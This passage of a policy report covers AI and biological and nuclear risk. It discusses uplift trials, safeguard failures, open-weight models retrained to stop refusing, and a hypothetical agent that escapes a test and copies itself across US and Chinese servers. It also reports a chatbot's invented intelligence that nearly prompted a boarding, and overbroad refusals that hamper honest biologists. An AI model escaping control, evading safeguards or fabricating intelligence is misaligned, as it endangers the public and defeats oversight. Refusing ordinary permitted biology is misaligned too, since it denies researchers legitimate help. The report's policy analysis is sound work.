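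In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement still applies and has no expiry date, but China is not a party to it. Washington and Moscow could state that it covers interference by AI, whether or not a human ordered it, which would probably be much easier than negotiating a new treaty.

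Scharre and Depp, looking back in 2026 at their earlier work on AI and nuclear stability, called China's agreement to human control "a valuable first step" with much work still to do. A rule on human control may be a better starting point for three-way arms control than limits on warhead numbers. China has refused to join numerical limits while its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and no set of numbers lets each power match the other two combined. All three countries can obey a rule on human control whatever the size of their arsenals, but Russia has resisted such language and would still have to accept it.

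## Preventing AI from helping to make biological weapons

The United States, Russia and China are already bound by the same ban on biological weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, acquire, transfer, stockpile or use biological weapons (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Nearly 190 states have joined, and Israel is the best-known state that has not. Unlike the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the BWC makes no exception for great powers.

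The convention lets members keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, such as developing vaccines or diagnostic tests, but not in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. This makes compliance hard to check, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can contain much the same equipment. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. Western governments accepted a treaty without inspectors, partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for nearly two decades, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

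In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can still complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused country may hold a veto there.

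A working group has been trying again since 2022, and any member can block its report. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), members had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft by the end of their August session. That figure overstates their progress, because some of the agreement was only informal and no member has to stand by any paragraph until all of them accept the whole text. The draft would create one body to review scientific developments and another to help members cooperate on peaceful biology. On verification, it mostly sets out what a further working group would discuss, so even full agreement on the draft would not start inspections. The United States has also raised questions about the words "legally binding."

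The group's last session runs from December 7 to 11. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding." The next two review conferences are in 2027 and 2032, while AI companies release new frontier models every few months.

A stronger convention would still deal mainly with governments. The existing one requires each member to outlaw biological weapons on its own territory, but such a law deters only people who fear punishment. Japan had been a member for about a decade when the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons there in the early 1990s. By most accounts, the cult failed because it lacked skill. A commercial AI model might supply some of that skill, but the company that sells it is not a party to the convention, and the convention has no rule about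 what information an AI model may provide to customers.

### How much AI helps people without training

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability a model gives someone beyond what they could do with other tools. It is the right thing to measure because much dangerous information was already in libraries and online before chatbots existed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which found that AI models helped novices little. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the companies' usual safety filters. Four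 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide margin of error.

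*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the trial's result was also due to the models giving a lot of bad advice. Many people read the trial as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get only by doing the work. One task required participants to choose materials before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that a lack of manual skill was the main obstacle. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual stage could be as high as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

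This weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, since developers can correct bad advice much faster than a novice can acquire years of practice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) likewise argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on novices' lack of laboratory experience as protection. They work at SecureBio, which works to reduce biological risks and helped with the reanalysis, so the two sources are not fully independent. Someone needs to repeat the trial with current models.

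AI helps much more with work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates what the novices achieved. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices had not learned to use them well.

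*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people plan attacks, which is a different skill from answering questions. In the study, 527 non-experts, 139 of them working on biology, wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a model that Amazon had not yet released. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model, and found no material uplift in biology. They found material uplift only in the radiological plans, and Amazon changed the model before release until it no longer crossed the threshold.

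An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an old one. The experts rated the model's biology instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 19% of cases. Nobody tried to carry out any of the plans.

### What developers have found

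Most developers published no comparable trials until recently. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared seven developers, only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources and a Claude model whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable, and it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. The groups were too small to estimate the uplift precisely.

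Newer Claude models appear more useful to people seeking this kind of help. In a trial on writing virology protocols, participants using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's safety report. Experts who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, and none gave it the top score. These figures show improvement between models, but not how much more either model helps than a search engine.

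Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as capable of helping with known biological or chemical weapons. It judges that the model falls short of being able to help with new ones, though it calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors," a risk that a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about new weapons for the later Mythos 5.1, but MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, objected that the tests with people may have involved fewer than ten experts.

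The research also has a gap that bears on the concern about well-resourced actors. Most of the controlled trials recruited novices, because people naturally worry about an amateur with a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more, since they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. No large public trial has tested people with this training in a laboratory.

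### Barriers at the model and at the DNA supplier

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate software to block what the models fail to refuse. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added restrictions because they could not rule out their models helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. Some of these restrictions are broad. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" wide range of biology questions made Anthropic's service switch from its newest public model to an older one. This makes the model less useful to honest biologists, who vastly outnumber terrorists.

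The restrictions also fail at times. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from 2025 models despite their safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked the users even though American law didn't require it to. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those from biological weapons, but most countries leave such decisions to the company.

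Another barrier is the screening of DNA orders, which comes later, when someone tries to turn a design into a physical organism. Laboratories usually order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have promised to do both since 2009. Unlike restrictions on AI models, screening works whichever model the customer used, even if they used none.

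But at the end of 2025 no major producing country legally required every seller to screen. American rules from 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but private buyers could still use companies that didn't. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a legal requirement in December 2025, but the EU's governments and parliament must adopt it before it becomes binding. Gounder still counted DNA screening among the gaps in American protection in September 2026.

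The voluntary system doesn't cover suppliers outside the consortium or laboratories that make DNA on their own machines. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening tools no longer recognised them, although the makers then improved the tools. Screening also costs money, so companies that do it are at a disadvantage against those that don't, and a customer refused by one country's suppliers can try another's. A law in one country helps, but common rules would help much more. DNA screening may be the clearest case in this field where international cooperation would achieve something that no country can achieve alone.

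### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious users, block them and correct weaknesses quickly. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have copied the weights. A competent user can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

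These models now know a great deal of biology. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared the company's open-weight model, Beam, with twelve others on 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. The models gave fully correct answers to between 48.3% and 61% of the questions, and Beam scored highest. A score of 31% was enough to beat the median expert, although the experts answered only questions in their own fields. Eight of the thirteen models came from Chinese companies.

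Such a test measures knowledge and troubleshooting, not success in laboratory work, where the novices of 2025 mostly failed. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, warns about the gap between test scores and an estimate of real-world risk. Still, these results make it hard to argue that expert-level advice is available only from a few companies that can monitor their users.

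Reflection AI decided to release Beam because it concluded that the model would add no material risk beyond that from models already available. This reasoning is sensible for one company and one release, since withholding a model does little good if people can download an equally capable one. The company also argues that open models let independent researchers find and fix weaknesses.

Risk can accumulate because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every developer accepts an increase of up to 2% over the existing risk, the risk could be almost 50% higher after 20 releases (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49), even though no developer broke its own rule. A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities would avoid this, but it would have to cover every developer of powerful open models, which would require an agreement that includes China. It also wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.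 DNA screening therefore becomes more important as open models improve.

### The Asilomar Process

Experts on weapons and AI developers rarely meet to discuss where a limit of this kind should lie. On April 8 and 9, 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, brought more than 100 of them together at Asilomar in California. They came from universities, governments, US national laboratories and AI companies. The conference began what the centre calls the Asilomar Process, and in June its secretariat published seven principles. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, state them as follows, in shortened form:

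1. AI must protect human survival. It should strengthen the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons and never weaken them.
2. Decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control. People must be able to review and override AI outputs even under severe time pressure, and civilian and military authorities must be able to audit the system.
3. AI governance must strengthen non-proliferation and strategic stability, including through confidence-building measures and limits on behaviour.
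4. AI developers must help to anticipate risks. They should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.
5. Monitoring and verification with AI must be responsible and ethical. Humans remain accountable for the conclusions, and the tools must not leak sensitive information.
6. AI governance must be globally inclusive. Limits on access to dangerous capabilities should go together with efforts to reduce the reasons for wanting them.
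7. AI must not enable disinformation about nuclear and biological weapons, or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The secretariat, not the participants or their governments, adopted these principles. The five people who signed them drew on the discussions, but the document is not binding. The fourth principle is for developers, while only governments can carry out the second and third.

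The nuclear principle is much stricter than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed to in 2024, because it covers the systems that advise leaders as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under it, governments should also deploy new surveillance and command systems only after showing that they reduce the risk of nuclear use. No nuclear power has accepted such a test, and it is hard to see how one could pass it without a record of real crises to study. The seven principles are less detailed on biological weapons, and none mentions DNA screening or open-weight models, which are probably the two most urgent practical questions.

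*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) explains why the organisers didn't start with a treaty. Arms control has traditionally limited things that states can define and count, but the danger of an AI model depends on who uses it and for what. Existing institutions are also struggling. Negotiators had already removed all mention of AI from the draft before the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed. The organisers want a standing forum where developers and security experts decide together which new capabilities need scrutiny or limits. Several leading AI companies and some states have endorsed the need for a continuing process, a much smaller commitment than accepting the principles.

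To put the fourth principle into practice, the forum would have to say which tests a developer must run, which results would delay a release, and which outsiders may see the results. It would also need some power over companies that ignore it. Asilomar's most famous meeting, where scientists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) in 1975, had this kind of follow-up. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for the research it funded, and laboratories followed them because they needed the money. Frontier AI companies depend mostly on private investors and customers, so governments would need other leverage, perhaps their own purchases of AI or a law.

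The process also has to become more international. The conference programme, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists speakers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none from a Chinese or Russian institution. Stanford scholars led the discussions of China and Russia. Shaw and colleagues concede that a process dominated by powerful Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy. They plan a second conference for April 2027 with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, where who attends from China will matter more than any change to the wording of the principles.

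### Whether biology is the easiest ground for agreement

Biological weapons are the one AI danger Jerry Brown has singled out, and the Bulletin also calls on governments to cooperate on it in its 2026 Doomsday Clock statement. The case for starting there is strong. A contagious disease released by terrorists in one great power could soon spread to the other. The United States and the Soviet Union managed to agree on the BWC during the Cold War. The most useful measures also require little sacrifice. A country gives up almost nothing by making DNA suppliers check their customers, whereas it risks falling behind a rival if it alone slows its frontier AI. In the terms of the racing game, cheating on such measures would bring hardly any reward.

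One reason to doubt this is that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on a massive scale, a worse record than it had on most nuclear treaties. Modern laboratories are no easier to inspect than those of 1972. There is also little trust between governments. The United States and China have accused each other over the origins of Covid-19, and Russia has accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the United States denies. Governments may find it harder to discuss AI and biology than AI and nuclear launch, because an expert who explains exactly why a model is dangerous may have to reveal something that would help a weapons maker.

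At the August talks in Geneva, members disagreed even over wording that would have obliged no one to do anything. The draft mentioned the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that Chinese researchers wrote with colleagues from Johns Hopkins University in the United States. The American delegation proposed deleting the sentence, according to CBW Events. China had wanted members to "endorse" the guidelines and said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Iran suggested "take note". On the session's last day, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a proposal on confidence-building measures, but members accepted an updated version that afternoon.

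Biology is probably the area where governments could most easily agree on measures against terrorists and criminals, but it is among the hardest for agreeing on what states do in their own laboratories. The United States and China would do better to negotiate these issues separately. Each could require DNA suppliers on its territory to screen orders, and let the other check its system by placing test orders, without either having to open a military laboratory. Open-weight models would be much harder to include, because Chinese companies compete by giving their models away, and China would see a limit on what they may release as an American attempt to win the AI race.

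## The talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials have been suspicious of each other in their formal talks on AI from the start. The first meeting took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to hold it. The American delegation, from the White House and the State Department, complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry, complained about American restrictions on China's technology companies. Both governments called the meeting constructive, but they published no joint statement and set no date for another.

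No second round took place under Biden, but he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments mostly discussed tariffs and chips. Xi mentioned AI as a possible area for cooperation when he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but official talks on it did not follow for almost a year.

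### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, restarted the process. He and Xi agreed there to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from Tsinghua University's CISS. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Beijing hoped to use the summit to extend the trade truce, gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue would fit those aims whether or not Chinese leaders worried about AI.

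In July, Reuters reported that the first session would be in September, before Xi's return visit. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described it as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. On September 20, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. They talked for eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Bessent then told an American broadcaster that both governments had agreed to open an "incident line" for AI emergencies and would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

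China's commerce ministry confirmed on September 24 that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, but trade negotiators were now in charge. One advantage is that Bessent and He meet often and have reasons to keep meeting. But AI safety is also now negotiated alongside tariffs, so either government can trade it for something else.

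Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. The White House published the results of the visit on its last day, and China published a list of eight results the next day. AI is seventh on the Chinese list.

### Where the two accounts differ

The two governments' September texts on AI are almost identical. The White House wrote that the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026," as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls it an "AI Dialogue" and says the next exchange "will occur in November 2026." In both texts, the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the countries agree to establish a channel for incidents.

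"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. CBS News reported that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government continued to write "AI." The disagreement over the name is probably harmless, but someone will have to define an "SI incident" before the channel opens, because none of the incidents of 2026 involved superintelligence as researchers use the word.

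The governments differ more seriously over what kind of relationship the dialogue belongs to. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described it as resting on "fairness and reciprocity." The Chinese list in September put "respect" first. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) recounts how Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained the terms to reporters. Respect includes each country's core interests, which for China means Taiwan above all, and fairness means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage." Trump and Bessent say openly that they want to stay ahead in AI, so American policy could already count as unfair by Wang's definition, which would give Beijing a justification if it wanted to suspend the talks.

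Wang also said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)). Neither government included that promise in its paragraph on the dialogue.

The American and Chinese accounts differed most after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by Guangming Online, does not mention the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced the next day. According to the report, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control," and Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Bessent may have accurately described a private exchange, or presented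 a general remark by Xi as a military commitment.

### How an incident channel works

Neither government has published rules for the channel. EconoTimes noted on November 17, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), that public statements left open who would staff it and what would follow an alert. The most detailed list of open questions comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-affiliated account. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on what the November session should cover, it asked which incidents governments must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens to a government that fails to report.

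The hardest choice is what should trigger a message. Huxiu cites a count by CLTR, a British research organisation, of 306 cases of AI getting out of control in July 2026. If each case produced an alert, there would be about ten a day, and the recipients would soon stop reading them. The channel therefore needs a high threshold, but according to Huxiu the two governments have not settled who decides whether something is a "serious national security threat." If the sender decides alone, it can stay silent whenever an incident is embarrassing. A better trigger would be an event the other government can check afterwards, such as software copying itself onto computers in that government's country, or an AI system disrupting a hospital or power grid there.

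Engineers at a company will usually be the first to notice a problem, and they must tell their government before it can tell the other one. Each government then needs an office that answers at any hour. Bessent has led on the American side, but according to Huxiu, China has not clearly said who would answer on its side. Treasury officials do not normally examine hostile software, so the messages would have to reach each country's cyber emergency team almost immediately.

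The first message can be short. It should state what happened and when, which systems the software has reached, whether the sender believes it was an accident, and when the next message will come. It should also help the receiver find the software, for example with digital fingerprints of its files and the internet addresses it contacts. Neither government would have to hand over a model or explain how it works.

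Speed matters more than completeness, but governments can't report incidents that companies haven't noticed. Anthropic found its models' intrusions only by searching old records, so the channel will need domestic rules that require developers to look for incidents and report them.

The receiver should confirm that the message is genuine, search its own networks, and tell the sender what it finds. It should also hold off on retaliation while it checks the explanation, though no agreement can force a government to wait.

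### The 1963 hotline and the calls China didn't answer

The Moscow-Washington hotline had a narrower purpose and much simpler rules. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans had needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The line that opened in August 1963 carried text between teleprinters, not speech. Each government wrote in its own language and the receiver translated. Leaders could reread a message and discuss it with advisers more easily than they could with a phone call. Operators sent test messages around the clock to detect any failure at once.

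The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved its value during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were for, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an intervention in the war. A message about a runaway AI agent would similarly explain an event that looks hostile.

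The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008, but they have a poor record of using such contacts in emergencies. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior official in Beijing. China cancelled several military channels after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and its defence minister refused an American call about the Chinese balloon in 2023.

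The equipment worked in those cases, but Chinese officers generally cannot speak for the government until the leadership has decided what to say, which takes time. Beijing has also treated military contact as a reward for good behaviour by Washington. Some Chinese strategists also say that a reliable crisis line would make it safer for American forces to operate close to China's coast, and they want those operations to be risky.

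These reasons apply less to AI accidents. A government that ignores a warning about spreading software leaves its own computers exposed. But the old habit could easily return if the first message came with an accusation or during a dispute over Taiwan. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, write that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking," and routine use is probably the best remedy available. Weekly test messages and alerts about minor incidents would give officials at both ends practice in answering, and would show early if nobody was answering.

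An incident from the spring of 2026 also shows how little a line can do about some AI errors. According to a CNN report recounted by Huxiu, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot during the war with Iran to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment a senior analyst reread the report and found that the intelligence had no basis, and the military called off the operation. CNN had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

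An AI channel probably wouldn't have caught this mistake, because officers who believe a ship is smuggling nuclear parts are unlikely to call its government to ask. The channel would have been useful if the boarding had gone ahead, since Washington could have quickly admitted that its software had invented the cargo. Huxiu suggests that CNN's September 18 story was connected to the incident line agreed two days later. The story may have added urgency, but the leaders had agreed on a dialogue in May, and officials were already planning the September session by July.

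### An agent loose in both countries

A made-up case shows why neither country could handle some incidents alone. A start-up in Texas adapts a Chinese open-weight model into an agent that looks for security flaws. During a test the agent escapes and begins copying itself onto poorly protected servers. Because it carries its own copy of the model, no company can switch it off remotely. The number of copies doubles every three hours. Three-quarters of them are on American servers and a quarter are on Chinese ones.

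The start-up notices at hour 12, when there are 16 copies. By hour 18 there are 64, with 48 in the United States and 16 in China. The table compares three responses at that point.

| Hours since the escape | Nobody cleans up | Only the United States cleans up | Both clean up but miss one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 64 copies | 16 | 1 |
| 24 | 256 | 64 | 4 |
| 36 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 64 |

If the Americans remove every copy on their own servers, they gain only six hours, because the 16 copies in China double twice and bring the total back to its earlier level by hour 24. If both countries act together and miss a single copy, they gain 18 hours, which might be long enough to find it. Real software would not spread this evenly, but acting together is still better than acting alone whenever copies can cross the border.

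Suppose that at hour 20 the agent shuts down the cargo system of a Chinese port. Without a warning, Chinese investigators see an attack from American addresses by software built on a Chinese model, and they may reasonably suspect that an American agency is trying to disguise its work. If Washington had sent the software's fingerprints at hour 15, the investigators could match them to the files at the port, and they would find that warning much easier to believe than an apology after the damage.

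The Americans would still face a difficult choice about when to tell China about the security flaw that the agent uses to spread. China needs to know about it to protect its servers, but American servers have the same flaw, and Chinese hackers could exploit it before the software's maker has a fix ready. The Americans might send the fingerprints and addresses immediately and withhold details of the flaw for a day or two, which would slow the Chinese clean-up.

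It is also unclear which government should give the warning in this case. Bessent has said, in EconoTimes' paraphrase, that either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its models." The model is Chinese, but the start-up that lost control of it is American. Under a rule based on who made the model, each government could wait for the other to act. It would be safer to require whichever government learns of the incident first to warn the other.

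### What each side wants and fears

The American government wants warnings without giving up its lead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the plan in New York on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He made no commitment to slow AI development, and he warned that "our interests will not always coincide" (ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

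Washington's main complaint is about copied technology. On September 8, three American government bodies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, according to Huxiu. China responded but still sent its negotiators to New York twelve days later. Bessent also complained about security after the Shenzhen meeting, saying that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the American lead was the best defence, AsiaOne reported. An official who believes this has good reason to want an incident channel but will hesitate to share tests that might help Chinese developers improve their models.

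American officials also worry that China would not report honestly. In the United States, a company's employees, customers or competitors may reveal an incident that the government would prefer to hide. A laboratory run by the Chinese state could more easily keep such an incident secret. The channel reduces this risk somewhat because it covers incidents that cross the border, and the affected country has its own evidence of those. American officials can't use it to learn of a loss of control that stays inside a Chinese data centre.

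China wants relief from export controls but has not received it. According to Huxiu, Greer said before the September talks that chip controls were not on the agenda. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a meeting at which the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly but did not resolve their disputes over chips.

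Beijing's deeper fear is that Washington will use safety to control Chinese technology. Huxiu reports that China insists on equal treatment so that the United States cannot define threats by itself. If Washington could declare any powerful Chinese model a serious threat, the incident channel would become another way to make complaints against Chinese companies. A trigger that both countries can check would partly address this fair concern.

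Some Chinese commentators think China is bargaining from strength. According to Asia Times (2026), they said in July that Washington had asked for talks because it feared falling behind, after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. Huxiu points to a ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points. With that gap, users would prefer the American model in only about 55% of direct comparisons. Votes on chatbot answers are weak evidence of how well models perform the long autonomous tasks that worry safety researchers, and Chinese models are still months behind in estimates based on a wider range of abilities. But a government that believes the two countries are nearly level will be less willing to accept the other's terms.

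The two countries also disagree about where AI rules should come from. On September 28, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the new mechanism was closer to the American approach, which focuses narrowly on safety and warnings, than to China's preference for broad multilateral rules. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. He said China was willing to talk through the dialogue but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China has also been promoting its own world AI organisation. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposes any global rules on AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

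The negotiators agreed quickly because they left chips, distillation and global rules out of the dialogue. Disputes over these issues can still wreck the dialogue, just as Pelosi's visit to Taiwan interrupted the climate talks in 2022.

### Track two dialogues

Experts discussed these questions well before the governments did. The best-known forum for scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met in Britain in October 2023. Its participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, with measures including incident reporting. The group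 met in Shanghai in July 2025 and warned of signs that advanced models deceive their developers.

Other groups are smaller or more private. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent people to meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University had been running for five years when Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. In October 2026, experts at a Brookings event discussed practical steps for the new official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

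Some evidence suggests that these meetings changed official policy, but it is thin. Some participants have access to officials. For example, Xue Lan, who spoke on the Sanders panel, has led an expert committee that advises China's government on AI governance. The scientists in Venice also asked for incident reporting two years before the two governments agreed to an incident channel. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to central participants in a US-China track two dialogue, as well as to people involved in the official negotiations, when it prepared its list of questions for the November session.

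However, the governments might have reached the same result without any of this. Hotlines are an old idea, and the governments may have been reacting to the summer of 2026, when American models broke into other people's computers. Governments can also influence what scholars say. Chinese scholars usually need permission to attend such meetings, so a position they bring to Venice or Washington may already have official approval. In that case, Americans can learn from track two dialogue what Beijing might accept, which is useful even if nobody is persuaded.

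The experts have probably done the most to prepare a vocabulary. Officials who meet for a day between arguments about tariffs have no time to work out what "loss of control" means in both languages. According to Yuyuan Tantian, people involved in the Chinese negotiations said the specific questions had to wait until November because time was very short in September. A shared list of incident types, drafted by scientists and tested on past cases, would give the negotiators a draft to edit.

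Yuyuan Tantian also heard from Jerry McNerney, a California state senator closer to Jerry Brown's tradition. He said that cooperation might move slowly in Washington but that California could go first and build trust. A crisis line would still have to connect to the federal government in Washington.

### Where the talks stood in early December 2026

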